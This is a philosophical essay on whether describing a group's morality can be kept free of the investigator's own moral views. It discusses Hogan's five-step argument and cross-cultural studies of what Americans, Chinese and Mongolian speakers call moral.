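# Can descriptive ethics be kept separate from normative ethics when investigators' own values shape what they count as ethics?

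## Describing a morality and taking a moral stand

Descriptive ethics is the study of what people or groups hold to be right, wrong, good or bad, without taking a side. Normative ethics is the attempt to say what is right, wrong, good or bad. An anthropologist who records that a village condemns divorce is doing descriptive ethics, and a philosopher who argues that divorce is permissible is doing normative ethics. Philosophers usually treat these as separate jobs, but anyone who wants to report a group's ethics must first decide which of the group's many rules are ethical ones. In *Defining Ethics*, the literary theorist Patrick Colm Hogan (2022) suspects that scholars rely on their own moral preferences when they decide. If he is right, whether descriptive and normative ethics can stay separate is partly a question of method, and the answer depends on a few distinctions that everyday talk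 about morality tends to blur.

### Three kinds of inquiry

Hogan illustrates the distinction with abortion. When the Pope calls abortion a sin, he is doing normative ethics. A historian who traces how Catholic views of abortion developed is doing descriptive ethics until she adds that those views are sound or mistaken. The two may use the same vocabulary. "The bishops of that century held abortion to be a grave sin" contains a moral word, but someone who sees nothing wrong with abortion could write it, and the bishops' letters and decrees would show whether it was true. Those records could not show whether the bishops were right, which would take arguments about abortion itself.

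The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, drew the same line with a comparison from medicine. A medical researcher looks for her own well-founded conclusions about what cures a disease, rather than recounting what other people have considered cures. Her conclusions may add to, support or contradict received opinion, and the writer on normative ethics treats received moral opinion in a similar way. One can extend the comparison to descriptive ethics, since a historian of medicine can report accurately that physicians bled feverish patients without anyone taking the report as a recommendation.

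Stevenson defines the subject of descriptive ethics as what people have "implicitly or explicitly" considered good or obligatory. An investigator can quote explicit convictions, but she has to reconstruct implicit ones from what people do, praise, punish and feel ashamed of. The people themselves may not have labelled these implicit rules, in which case the investigator supplies the label.

Besides descriptive and normative ethics there is metaethics, which Stevenson preferred to call analytical ethics. It is the study of moral thinking, including what "right" means, what sort of reasons can support a moral conclusion, and whether such conclusions can be proved. Socrates was doing metaethics when he asked whether virtue can be taught. The moral philosopher William Frankena (1973) gives the same threefold division in *Ethics*, a widely used textbook, and counts how to distinguish the moral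 from the non-moral among the questions of metaethics. If he is right, an anthropologist who wants only to describe a morality still depends on an answer from outside descriptive ethics.

Metaethics may not be able to say what morality is without relying on values. Frankena's textbook does exclude making value judgements from metaethics. But in a 1967 essay, which the philosopher Stephen Stich quotes at length in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (2019), Frankena distinguished two inquiries into what morality is. One describes the concept people already have. The other proposes the concept they ought to have, and Frankena called this inquiry normative and said it was the one he was mainly engaged in. The textbook and the essay are hard to reconcile unless "normative" covers more than moral approval, which it does. A scholar can recommend a definition because it is clear or because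 it makes for better theories, and that is a value judgement but not a moral one. Someone's choice of a definition therefore doesn't by itself show that their moral opinions influenced it.

### Two senses of "morality"

The noun "morality" has two senses, which match the difference between the historian and the Pope. Bernard Gert and Joshua Gert call them descriptive and normative in *The Definition of Morality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions. Much of moral theory is a dispute about what those conditions are. Some philosophers include impartiality, for example, or ignorance of one's own place in society.

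Ordinary phrasing often shows which sense of "morality" is meant. "The morality of the ancient Greeks" uses the word descriptively, and we can compare that morality with other moralities. "Morality forbids torture" uses it normatively, and in this sense the word has no plural. A descriptive code exists because somebody holds it, whereas the normative code is defined by what people would endorse if they met the conditions, so no society or person may ever have lived by it.

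Gert and Gert compare the descriptive and normative senses of "morality" with two senses of "food". "Food" can mean whatever people regard as food, or whatever they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. The things people actually regard as food have little in common, since some are neither digestible nor nourishing, and people reject many things that are both. We can still work out what it would be rational to eat. Similarly, the moralities of actual societies might have little in common even if morality in the normative sense had a definite content.

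Distinguishing the descriptive sense of "morality" from the normative one doesn't establish that the normative sense refers to anything. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz think it doesn't, because in their view the only moralities are the codes that societies and individuals actually hold. A relativist and someone who firmly believes in moral truth can still agree about what the historian of Catholic doctrine is doing.

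Describing a morality and taking a moral stand differ in what a person commits to by accepting a claim. As an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, an outsider can accept an account of a group's morality without committing herself to any view of how she should behave. Someone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense must regard certain acts as immoral, perhaps including acts that tempt her. If it is unclear which kind of claim a sentence makes, and a reader could agree with it and still sensibly ask, "Should I live that way?", the sentence is probably descriptive.

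In *Moral Point of View*, the philosopher Paul Bloomfield (2019) shows how much the descriptive and normative usages of "morality" can differ. On the descriptive usage, a set of principles counts as someone's morality if it has a certain authority in that person's life, so both Gandhi and Hitler had a moral point of view. On the normative usage, the principles must also meet a substantive requirement, often that they take account of other people's interests, and a code that fails it is not a morality at all. Bloomfield reports that, according to the philosopher Stephen Darwall, the ancient Greeks had no theory of morality, rather than a false one.

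A historian who adopted a usage like Darwall's would leave out part of the history. Some philosophers openly accept a milder version of this. Gert and Gert note that a person who believes in moral truth may count a society's code as a morality, even in the descriptive sense, only if it at least roughly resembles the true one. Such a person brings normative ethics into the description deliberately and in plain view, whereas Hogan is concerned with scholars who mean to keep it out.

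### Frankena's two contrasts

The adjective "moral" is ambiguous too, and the confusion it causes is harder to notice. Frankena distinguishes two uses by their opposites. When the opposite is "immoral", the word expresses praise, as in "She did the moral thing". When the opposite is "non-moral", as in "moral problems", "moral codes" and "moral arguments", the word only identifies the kind of thing being discussed. A moral argument in this sense is distinct from one about law, taste or money, but it may still be a bad argument made by a bad person. "Ethical" has the same two uses.

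Stich raises the puzzle of whether rules about what to wear at funerals belong to morality or etiquette. Suppose that mourners in two towns wear black, and that in each town a man comes to a funeral in a yellow suit. In the first town, people wince and say that he cannot have known the custom, and that the suit would have been fine if the family had asked for bright colours. In the second, people are angry and say that he has wronged the dead woman, and that the family had no power to permit the suit. An investigator who interviews people in both towns may reasonably report that the dress rule belongs to etiquette in the first and to morality in the second.

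She has not said whether the man in yellow did wrong in either place. She may think the second town's belief is a superstition and that the dead cannot care about suits. A colleague who shares the belief could read the same interviews and classify the rule the same way. They would agree that the rule is moral as opposed to non-moral, but disagree about whether wearing yellow is moral as opposed to immoral. Even an odd conviction can count as moral in the first sense. Gert and Gert imagine someone raised to believe that it is morally wrong for grown men to wear shorts, and this can be a moral judgement even if there is little reason to accept it.

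People misunderstand each other when they confuse the contrasts. Someone who protests that Hitler had no morality is most likely condemning him. If so, the descriptive usage does not contradict the protest. But the same words could mean that whatever guided Hitler was not a moral code, which is a claim about classification that condemnation alone does not support.

In the funeral example, the investigator classified the rules by asking, roughly, whether the family's permission would have excused the yellow suit. If she had asked instead whether the suit injured anyone, she might have classified both towns' rules as etiquette. Frankena's distinction shows that someone can classify a rule without approving or disapproving of it, which helps the case for keeping descriptive ethics separate from normative ethics, but it cannot show that her choice of test was free of moral opinion.

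### Why the gap between "is" and "ought" does not settle the matter

The separation of facts from values is probably most familiar from David Hume. In 1740 Hume remarked that writers on morals would reason for a time about God or human affairs using "is", then switch to "ought" without notice. He wanted an explanation, since "ought" expresses a new relation and it seemed inconceivable how anyone could deduce it from quite different ones. Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought the step impossible or only that writers should give a reason for it. On the stronger reading, no set of purely factual premises yields a moral conclusion.

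That principle gives the historian of Catholicism some protection. She can report that generations of bishops condemned abortion without endorsing the condemnation, because it does not follow from their condemning it that abortion is wrong. This might suggest that describing a morality involves no moral stand as long as the conclusions contain no "ought".

But Hume's point concerns what one may infer from facts already stated, and the present worry is about how an investigator selects those facts. The author of a chapter on "the ethics of the second town" might include the rules against theft and fraud but leave out funeral dress, because she feels that clothing is too trivial to be a matter of ethics. Every sentence in the chapter may be true, and she has derived no "ought" from any "is". A reader will still come away believing that the town's ethics is mostly about property, because of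 the author's own sense of what matters morally. This can happen whether or not values can be derived from facts, since even a valid derivation would not determine which of the town's rules an investigator should write down.

### Deciding which rules are the ethical ones

Every society has some rules that are not moral rules. Gert and Gert therefore hold that any definition of "morality" in the descriptive sense has to specify which of a society's codes count as moral. They point out that even small societies without writing sometimes distinguish morality from law and religion. The moral domain is the set of acts, rules or judgements that a person, a group or an investigator classes as moral rather than non-moral. A criterion of the moral is the test an investigator uses to draw the boundary of that domain.

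The investigator cannot identify moral judgments by vocabulary alone, because "good", "right" and "ought" all have non-moral uses. Frankena's examples are that one ought to buy a new suit and that the right thing to do on fourth down with thirteen yards to go is to punt. Morality also overlaps with law, since both forbid murder, and resembles etiquette in that no legislature enacts it. Prudence, the care of one's own interests, often recommends the same honest conduct that morality demands.

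Anthropologists have often recorded other people's rules without stating what makes a rule moral. In a 1962 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Abraham Edel complained that they took morality for granted and neither explained nor analysed it. He saw a danger that they would merge it with social control in general. His complaint still partly applies. Anthropologists have since made ethics a subject in its own right, but Michael Klenk concluded in a 2019 survey of this work that it did not readily separate moral considerations from prudential or aesthetic ones.

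An omission of this kind can decide large questions by default. In 1957 the philosopher John Ladd published a detailed study of the rules that guided Navajo people's conduct, and the rules he described were largely egoistic. Stich argues that if these rules make up a morality, then a morality can rest mainly on self-interest, and that if they do not, then arguably the Navajo whom Ladd studied had no moral code, and having one is not a human universal. More fieldwork might show more exactly how the rules worked, but it could not by itself show whether such rules are moral ones. Frankena commented on the case that only someone who already has an idea of what a morality is can look at Navajo life and report that it contains one.

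## The argument that an investigator's values decide what counts as ethics

*Defining Ethics* is the first chapter of Hogan's book *Literature and Moral Feeling*, which is about how stories and emotions shape moral thought. In the descriptive first half of the book, Hogan looks for patterns in people's ethical thinking across unrelated literary traditions, and in the second half he argues for his own moral views. He therefore had a practical reason to ask whether a writer with strong moral opinions can keep them out of the descriptive half, and he doubts that anyone can do so entirely.

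### Stated opinions and unstated ones

Hogan thinks a scholar's values enter a descriptive study in two ways. The obvious way is through the moral opinions she states and defends, which could in principle distort her account of other people's ethics. Hogan does not find it very hard to keep the two apart, and he offers himself as an example. He sorts moral outlooks by the kind of story they resemble. A romantic outlook favours free individual choice and opposes sorting people by group identity, while a heroic one prizes loyalty to the group and obedience to authority. Hogan leans towards the romantic outlook and finds preference for one's own group "highly immoral". He still counts group loyalty as an ethical outlook, and even includes the Fascist's devotion to the state among ethical systems. Readers who know his own view can check whether he has described the opposing one fairly.

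The other way an investigator's values can enter a study is through the definition of ethics, as in the imagined chapter that left out a town's rules on funeral dress. An investigator can leave out loyalty without ever writing "loyalty is not really a moral matter." Hogan considers this influence more implicit and potentially more troublesome.

A scholar may not know which of his own preferences to look out for. In *Reply to Singer*, part of an exchange with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, Hogan writes that fear of separation from loved ones moves him more strongly than other emotions. He says that people who know him can see this fairly easily, but that he did not realise it until he worked out his account of descriptive ethics. Hogan was discussing the sources of moral opinions, not the definition of ethics, but someone who does not know what sways his moral judgement will find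 it hard to check whether it has also swayed his idea of what morality is.

### The argument in five steps

Hogan gives his reasoning in a few short paragraphs and does not number the premises. In numbered form it runs as follows:

1. To describe a group's ethics, an investigator needs a criterion of the moral.
2. She cannot get one by following people's use of the word "ethical", because languages lack exact equivalents and speakers of the same language differ over what the word means and what it covers.
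3. She must therefore interpret what people say and do in order to decide what counts as their ethics.
4. Investigators tend to favour the interpretation that fits their own moral preferences.
5. Those preferences therefore affect how investigators describe and explain ethics.

Steps 3 and 5 are inferences, so the argument rests on the other three.

Investigators most need a criterion for what counts as ethics if ethics is not a natural kind. In a footnote Hogan denies that it is one, meaning by "natural kind" a set of phenomena that play a coherent causal role in evolution. He thinks empathy and the ability to work out what others are thinking are natural kinds, while ethics is a set of responses and behaviours that arise from several such processes and that we can group together. If Hogan is right, no discovery could settle whether funeral dress belongs to ethics in the way that studying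 ancestry could settle whether bats are birds.

Not every study needs a criterion, however. The psychologists Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, give the example of a theory that disgust makes people more willing to punish unusual sexual behaviour. Researchers could confirm or refute this theory whether or not anybody calls the punishment, the behaviour or the disgust "moral". That seems right, and it limits premise 1 to claims about morality as such, for example that disgust makes all moral judgements more intense, or that a certain people's ethics is mostly about property. Hogan does need a criterion, because he hopes to identify features of ethical thought in general.

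The case against following people's usage depends on distinguishing a word's meaning (the concepts people connect with it) from its extension (the things they apply it to). Two speakers may both take "unethical" to mean "seriously wrong" but apply it to different acts, or apply it to the same acts but mean different things by it. So an investigator who pools everything that anyone calls ethical can't generally assume she has found a single social or psychological phenomenon. This conclusion is compatible with the view of Giner-Sorolla and colleagues that psychologists do well to study whatever people call moral, and when and why they call it that, since such a study can succeed even if those things have little in common. But a psychologist who studied only English speakers this way would need another criterion before she could compare her results with the ethics of people whose language has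 no equivalent word.

An example about two video pirates shows how much interpretation step 3 can involve. One man stops copying videos because he fears fines he can't afford. Another stops because someone convinces him that copying hurts the artists, and he feels guilty. Hogan counts only the guilty man's decision as an ethical response, although both men now behave the same way. He adds that the guilty man need not have had any explicitly ethical thoughts. An investigator who looked only for what the two men called "unethical" might find nothing to record. To classify their decisions as Hogan does, she has to judge what their motives were and which motives are ethical.

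### Jones and Smith

Hogan's main example concerns two people who use the word "unethical" differently. Jones applies it to some harmless acts that break social conventions, though he admits that the conventions could change. Smith divides the matters that Jones calls ethical into "ethical" and "conventional" ones. Hogan does not specify an act, but if it were wearing a hat at the dinner table, Jones would call it unethical and Smith would say it only breaks a convention. An investigator has to report what Jones's ethics covers.

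The investigator could take Jones at his word and report that his ethics is larger than Smith's and includes a rule about hats. But she risks crediting him with a view he does not hold. Jones may use the same word for hats and theft but treat them quite differently, perhaps without noticing, so that he would feel guilty about a theft for years but forget about the hat before the meal is over.

Alternatively, she could report that Jones draws the same line as Smith but that his loose vocabulary hides it. She then risks leaving out one of his moral convictions, because Jones may sincerely believe that a guest who keeps his hat on wrongs his hosts.

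Hogan describes both risks as though there were a fact about how far Jones's ethics extends, and to some degree there is. The investigator could watch how Jones reacts to hats and to theft, and ask what he thinks of foreigners who dine in hats. She could learn whether he distinguishes the two offences, but not whether his distinction is the one between ethics and convention. Suppose Jones feels guilty about wearing a hat at dinner but readily agrees that a new custom would make it acceptable. An investigator whose criterion is guilt will classify the rule against it as ethical, while a colleague who counts only rules that no custom could change will classify it as conventional, even if they agree about all of Jones's attitudes.

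The investigator's moral preferences could thus lead her to misjudge what Jones thinks or influence which of his thoughts she counts as ethical. As in the Navajo case, more observation can correct only the misjudgement.

### Hogan's suspicion

The argument's only premise about investigators' psychology is that they favour readings that fit their own moral preferences. Hogan introduces it with "My suspicion is" and thinks it true of "almost all" of us, but he cites no experiment for it and names no scholar who has misread someone like Jones. Shortly before, he presents a similar claim as a result of the difficulties with the word "ethical", but it does not follow from them. If usage doesn't settle what an investigator should count as ethical, she has to rely on something else, which could be her moral opinions but could also be her teacher's definition or whatever is easiest to measure. The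 premise therefore needs its own evidence, and the most direct place to look is the history of how psychologists have defined morality.

It is also unclear what the premise predicts. An investigator who believes that morality is about harm may find it absurd to moralise about hats and charitably assume that Jones does not mean it. But she might equally take him at his word, because that makes him a good example of the moralising she dislikes. Unless someone specifies beforehand which reading her values should favour, either one can seem to confirm the suspicion that they shaped her judgement.

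Even so, the suspicion is plausible. Gert and Gert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly notice that theorists who define moral codes by their function often seem to name the function they think morality should serve, not the one actual moralities serve. Hogan, in *What Literary Universals Are and What Culture Is Not*, makes the broader claim that scholars' ideas are "more contingent and personal" than a simple chain of evidence and inference, and he begins the article with a short memoir of his own intellectual development.

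*Defining Ethics* contains a more specific instance. Hogan classes obedience out of fear of punishment as prudence rather than ethics, though he knows that many people would disagree. Part of his defence is that helping a neighbour out of fellow feeling is more ethically praiseworthy than helping out of fear of torment after death. Many people would accept that comparison, but a motive can be less praiseworthy without being non-moral. Hogan uses a judgement about what is morally better to support a decision about what counts as moral at all. This is a single case from the scholar who proposed the premise, so it is weak support for a claim about almost everyone.

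### How much the argument establishes

Readers could draw three conclusions from the argument. The weakest is that choosing a criterion for what counts as moral is normative in some sense. A stronger one is that investigators' moral preferences drive the choice, and the strongest is that these preferences distort the findings. A reader can accept the weakest and reject the other two.

The weakest conclusion follows from the first three steps, provided that choosing a definition involves judging it better than the alternatives. It does not depend on doubting anyone's motives. It also allows descriptive ethics to be kept fully separate from moral opinion because, as Frankena's remarks on definition suggested, a scholar can prefer a definition for its clarity. In *Questioning origins*, a study of theories about how morality evolved, the philosopher Rebekka Hufendiek (2025) likewise grants that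 choosing a concept might rest entirely on epistemic values, such as consistency and fit with the evidence, but she does not think this is true of morality.

The conclusion that moral preference drives the choice requires premise 4. Hufendiek reaches a related conclusion without relying on anyone's psychology. She uses the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's notion of a mixed claim, which is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement, not an epistemic one. "Commuting harms wellbeing" can be a mixed claim. A researcher may measure wellbeing by asking people how happy they are simply because that is easy, but a strict Aristotelian who thinks that only virtuous people can flourish will still object to the measure on ethical grounds.

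Hufendiek argues that claims about the origin of morality are mixed in the same way. The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces morality to attachment and care, which she explains through the evolution of the mammalian brain. Another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, thinks ethics proper began much later, when people adopted rules to correct failures of altruism. Hufendiek thinks they disagree little about the facts, since Kitcher accepts that caring evolved but counts it as a precursor of morality. Even if Churchland concentrated on care for purely practical reasons, such as the available evidence, Hufendiek thinks her account would still emphasise an ethics of care over one of equal rights.

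If this is correct, a criterion can involve moral assumptions even when the investigator's moral preferences did not influence her choice. But Hufendiek may overstate how much moral opinion the choice involves. Churchland could consistently say that morality began with care and that justice should override care whenever they conflict. Hufendiek describes the difference between Churchland and Kitcher as metaethical, because it concerns what sort of motive makes behaviour genuinely moral. One can take a side on that question without preferring one set of moral rules to another.

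Premise 5 is only that preferences affect description and explanation, which is not enough to show that they distort the findings. The effect may be large. Jones's hat rule, for example, is a counterexample to the theory that all ethical rules grow out of sympathy only if the investigator counts it as ethical rather than conventional. But two investigators who openly use different criteria may both describe Jones accurately. Hogan's claim that preferences are likely to "color" what we select as ethics is weaker than the claim that the resulting descriptions are false.

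An investigator distorts her findings if she gets Jones's attitudes wrong or presents as a discovery something that her criterion guaranteed. Hufendiek suspects Kitcher of the second mistake. As she reads him, he treats correcting altruism's failures as a standard of moral progress because it was the original function of ethics. But it was the original function only if ethics began with those corrections and not with the caring that came before them, and Kitcher assumed this when he decided what to count as ethics. Hufendiek therefore thinks his reasoning begins to look circular.

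Another danger is that researchers never make certain observations. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues complain that developmental psychologists have concentrated on obligations concerning welfare, rights, fairness and justice, and so have missed other things that inform people's moral evaluations. They say a narrow definition may neglect acts such as eating a taboo food or having sex with a sibling. If the psychologists state their definition, readers will know that the findings leave such acts out, but they still won't learn how people judge those acts.

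Hogan thinks the likely interference of moral preferences gives scholars more reason to keep the distinction between descriptive and normative ethics in mind, not a reason to give it up. We can say that an investigator's opinions have interfered with her account of Jones only if we can tell her opinions from his. In *Ethical Universals*, Hogan (2025) still insists on the difference. If Nazi propaganda had persuaded everyone alive, he writes, fascist beliefs would be universal but no more valid. He maintains this even though he denies that there are any objective facts about what is right. However, his five steps do not show that paying more attention to the distinction reduces the interference, and such attention may do little about preferences that investigators have not noticed in themselves.

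## What people themselves call moral

An investigator who distrusts her own sense of what counts as ethics could ask the people she studies which of their rules are moral and record their answers, even if she disagrees. Hogan's second premise is that usage varies too much for these answers to give her a criterion. His Jones and Smith are imaginary, but researchers have asked real people in several countries the same question.

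Researchers have good reasons to ask people which rules they consider moral. The philosopher Edouard Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, argues that how people distinguish moral rules from other rules affects how willing they are to obey a rule, change it, or punish those who break it. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, add that theorists have never agreed on what makes a rule moral, so a test built on one theory's definition assumes that the other theories are wrong. They hoped to avoid this problem by asking ordinary people.

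### Fifty rules and five groups of Americans

In Levine and colleagues' Moral Questionnaire, participants read a rule that some group accepts, such as that adults should not eat pasta with their fingers, and rate how far they agree with it. They then rate, on a seven-point scale, whether their judgement is a moral judgement or some other kind. The researchers classify the rule using only the second rating. Someone who rejects a rule can call her rejection a moral judgement, so the questionnaire separates classifying a rule from approving of it, as Frankena's contrast between "non-moral" and "immoral" requires. The researchers then use cluster analysis, a statistical procedure, to group the rules that participants rated alike.

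For the main study, informants from four religions listed rules that their communities follow. The researchers drew ten rules at random from each religion and added ten others, making fifty for the questionnaire. About fifty Americans from each of five groups then filled it in.

In the secular participants' answers, eight of the fifty rules formed a moral cluster, and all eight concerned harm, justice or rights. The Jewish participants' moral cluster contained the same eight, and most of the Jewish rules formed a small cluster separate from the moral one. The Mormon participants' moral cluster contained the eight plus seven Mormon rules. The Muslim participants' moral cluster contained seven of the eight and nine of the ten Muslim rules, while the Hindu participants' answers showed no clear division. The main findings held up when the researchers repeated the study with new participants,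 and neither political views nor how religious participants were explained them.

An investigator who followed her informants' usage would therefore report that the ethics of these Muslims includes nearly all the religious rules on the list and that the ethics of these Jews includes hardly any of theirs. This could reflect an important difference in religious outlook or a difference in how the two groups of Americans use the English word "moral".

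The Hindu result is particularly hard to interpret. Only 36 per cent of the Hindu participants were native English speakers, compared with more than 90 per cent of the Jewish, Mormon and secular ones. Levine and colleagues accept that Hindus may draw a similar line with a word other than "moral", and that their sample may have mixed several different traditions.

The method also involved more interpretation than just asking people. The researchers first tried the questionnaire on 690 philosophers and 199 other Americans. They considered it validated because these participants separated rules about harm or rights from all other rules, as earlier work had reported of such people. They also had to decide how many clusters each group's answers formed. For the Muslim participants they chose three and treated the highest-rated cluster as the moral one. But when Machery described the questionnaire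 in 2012, he wrote that more than two clusters would suggest that people do not distinguish moral from non-moral rules and instead sort rules into three kinds. The Muslim participants therefore had no moral domain by that standard, though they had a large one by the standard of the 2021 article, which Machery co-wrote.

None of these decisions seems to reflect anyone's moral preferences, so they don't support Hogan's suspicion about investigators. But they do support the earlier step in Hogan's argument, that an investigator has to interpret what people say before she can report what their ethics covers.

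People don't have to differ in religion to disagree about which issues are moral issues. Stich reports that Wright and colleagues found in 2013 that American college students varied considerably when asked whether an issue was a moral one. The question did not have to be translated for these students. If they disagree, "whatever English speakers call moral" does not pick out a single set of issues.

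### Killing and spitting in Chinese

Differences between languages can be larger. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues compared the English word "immoral" with the Chinese *bu daode*. To check the translation, they asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong for the Chinese word for "immoral". Fifteen wrote *bu daode*, and another 31 students all preferred it to a word closer to "evil".

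In their first study, 609 students in five cities gave examples of what a "really immoral" person does. Stealing and harming others were the most common answers in Vancouver and Melbourne, and littering and spitting in the street were the most common in Shanghai. This might have shown only what came to mind first. In a second study the researchers therefore gave 480 students the same list of 26 acts and asked them to label each as "immoral", as "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", or as not wrong at all. These are some of the percentages who chose "immoral":

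| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Stealing someone's belongings | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Being disrespectful to parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Littering | 20 | 35 | 67 |
| Spitting on a public street | 11 | 42 | 70 |

The Beijing students who did not call killing immoral still called it wrong, but said that "immoral" was not the best word. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may see killing as a matter for the law, too extreme to be about morality. Another possibility is that *bu daode* is too mild a word for it. Similarly, an English speaker who thinks murder is inappropriate might hesitate to call it that because the word is too weak.

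In a third study, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese rated the same acts for harmfulness and incivility. Among the Americans, the share who called an act immoral had a correlation of 0.92 with its average harm rating. Among the Chinese participants, that correlation was only 0.27, while the correlation with incivility was 0.83. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful but differed much more over which acts to call immoral.

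Answers from Hong Kong fall between those from Beijing and the West on most of the acts in the table, although the Hong Kong students answered in Chinese and read the same word as the students in Beijing. Buchtel and colleagues infer that culture, and not only the choice of translation, affected the answers. This is a good reply to the objection that the differences come from translation, but the same written word can differ in meaning between two places. Moral education in Hong Kong has drawn on both Chinese and Western traditions, and *bu daode* may have moved closer to the English "immoral" there.

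Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and bu daode, unculturedness and bu wenming*, asked some participants to list immoral acts and others to list uncultured ones. Killing appeared on 82 per cent of American lists of immoral acts and on 2 per cent of Chinese ones. The Chinese lists of immoral and uncultured acts largely overlapped. Spitting, for instance, was common on both, but no American listed it as immoral. The figures also suggest that Western usage is not uniform, since killing appeared on only 38 per cent of the Lithuanian lists of immoral acts. The researchers considered and rejected two other Chinese translations of "immoral", one of which means roughly "unlawful".

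### A Mongolian word for "morality"

Some languages had no word for "moral" until people needed to translate it from another language. Machery cites linguistic work by Anna Wierzbicka that found words for "ought", "good" and "bad" in every language, but not for "moral". In *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, Berniūnas (2019) explains roughly how Mongolian got its term. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.) At the beginning of the Soviet era, Mongolians coined *yos surtakhuun* to translate the European notion of morality, which had reached them through Russian. *Yos* was an old word with meanings that include rule, custom, habit, principle and etiquette, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "those things that have been taught". The compound is now used freely in newspapers and children's books.

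To find out what *yos surtakhuun* covers, Berniūnas asked 95 people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, to list actions that fit the term and actions that are the opposite. Respect was by far the most common item on the positive lists, and disrespect on the negative ones. Mongolian friends told him that this respect extends to the natural environment, so polluting a river could be disrespectful. Participants also mentioned not being a burden or nuisance to others, which children learn early by not pestering adults with trivial questions. Lying, stealing and violence appeared on some negative lists, but only two people mentioned killing.

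The Mongolian lists were short, with about three items each, perhaps partly because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. Berniūnas compared them with American lists from people who had been told to give at least five examples. Killing might well have appeared more often in longer Mongolian lists, but this would not explain why respect came first.

Suppose an investigator is reporting these lists in English. If she translates *yos surtakhuun* as "morality", she will report that morality for young Mongolians is chiefly about respect and that killing is marginal to it. If she translates it as "proper conduct", she will report from the same lists that young Mongolians associate proper conduct with respect. That is much less surprising, and it tells her little about their attitude to killing. The dictionary supports "morality", but the lists are evidence that the dictionary is misleading.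 She cannot use them to show that the Mongolian word differs in meaning from "moral" and also treat them as a complete account of what Mongolians find morally important.

Berniūnas advises researchers not to trust dictionaries, and he considers the word "moral" unsuitable for cross-cultural research because it carries Western associations. He thinks a psychologist who has found that people everywhere care about fairness should call this a sense of fairness, not a sense of morality.

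Findings can change a lot when researchers avoid the word, as an earlier study shows. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) gave 266 Mongolian students short stories and asked whether what someone did was "wrong". In one, a bored young man punches a stranger in the face for fun. Of the 43 students who read it, 41 called the punch wrong, and 34 of those 41 also said it would still be wrong if an authority they respected allowed it and if it happened in a country where everyone accepted it. The results for driving off with a herder's sheep were similar. An investigator who had only the lists of *yos surtakhuun* might have concluded that violence and theft were minor matters for young Mongolians.

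### Whose concept is "our" concept?

Many philosophers have treated defining morality as a descriptive task, in which they analyse the concept we already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* counts R. M. Hare and H. L. A. Hart among them. Stich, one of Levine's co-authors, thinks the studies of usage create a serious problem for this project. If Mormons, Jews, Chinese students and secular Americans have different concepts of morality, he asks, which of them are "we"? And once someone has picked a group, why should its concept matter more than the others in deciding whether some people's code is a morality? Stich admits he has no idea how to answer. Without an answer, he thinks, analysing "our" concept may be fascinating as cognitive anthropology but has no clear philosophical interest.

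An investigator doing descriptive ethics may accept that her work is anthropology. She can report what Mormons call moral and what secular Americans call moral without deciding who is using the word correctly. Stich's question becomes pressing when she compares the two groups. Suppose she wants to know whether Mormons have more moral rules than secular Americans. If she uses each group's own concept, she may be counting two different kinds of thing. If she applies the secular concept to both, she lets one group decide what counts as a moral rule for the other.

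She could reply that she writes for English-speaking readers and so uses the concept they understand. This is a reasonable practical choice, and it doesn't imply that their concept is better than anyone else's. But it assumes that her readers share a single concept. The Americans in Levine's study all answered in English, and the Mormons among them would have drawn the boundary of morality differently from the secular participants.

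### Loose speech or a different concept

Stich's objection assumes that people who apply "moral" to different things have different concepts of morality, but some of them may only be using the word loosely. Someone who calls every vacuum cleaner a "Hoover" can still tell the brands apart when he needs a spare part, and Hogan's Jones may be using "unethical" in the same way. People could also share a concept even if none of them spoke loosely. In *Representations of moral violations*, Landy (2016) separates the acts that people class as moral violations from the features they associate with such violations, such as being wrong in every culture. People could agree on all the features and still class different acts as violations.

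Levine's results allow the reading that Mormons, Muslims and Jews share a concept of morality but disagree about whom their religious rules apply to. Levine and colleagues suggest that the groups may differ in whether they call these rules moral partly because Mormons and Muslims seek converts while Jews generally do not. Perhaps all three groups understand a moral rule as one that binds everybody. Mormons and Muslims would then call their religious rules moral because they want everyone to follow them, and Jews would not because they regard most of theirs as binding only on Jews.

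To test this, researchers would need to compare what people call moral with how they respond when someone breaks the rule. Levine and colleagues did this for Americans in general, asking a further 143 participants to consider violations of rules from the moral and non-moral clusters. Participants rated violations of the moral rules higher on all ten measures, including guilt, anger and deserved punishment. But the researchers did not repeat this test for each religious group. A Muslim who calls a rule of her religion moral and a Jew who declines to call one of hers moral might feel equally guilty about breaking them. In every group, people were also more inclined to call a judgement moral the more strongly they agreed or disagreed with the rule, so some answers may reflect strength of feeling as much as a view about the kind of rule.

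The Chinese evidence is also incomplete. Buchtel and colleagues consider whether *bu daode* might have the same psychological consequences as "immoral" even though it applies to different acts. They cite a study that used the same translation and found that people's sense of moral conviction predicted support for ostracising others in much the same way in China and the United States, which is some evidence of a shared concept. But if the two words had all the same consequences, people in Beijing might shun someone who spits in the street more than they shun a murderer, which Buchtel and colleagues admit would be strange. Their own studies did not measure whom participants would shun.

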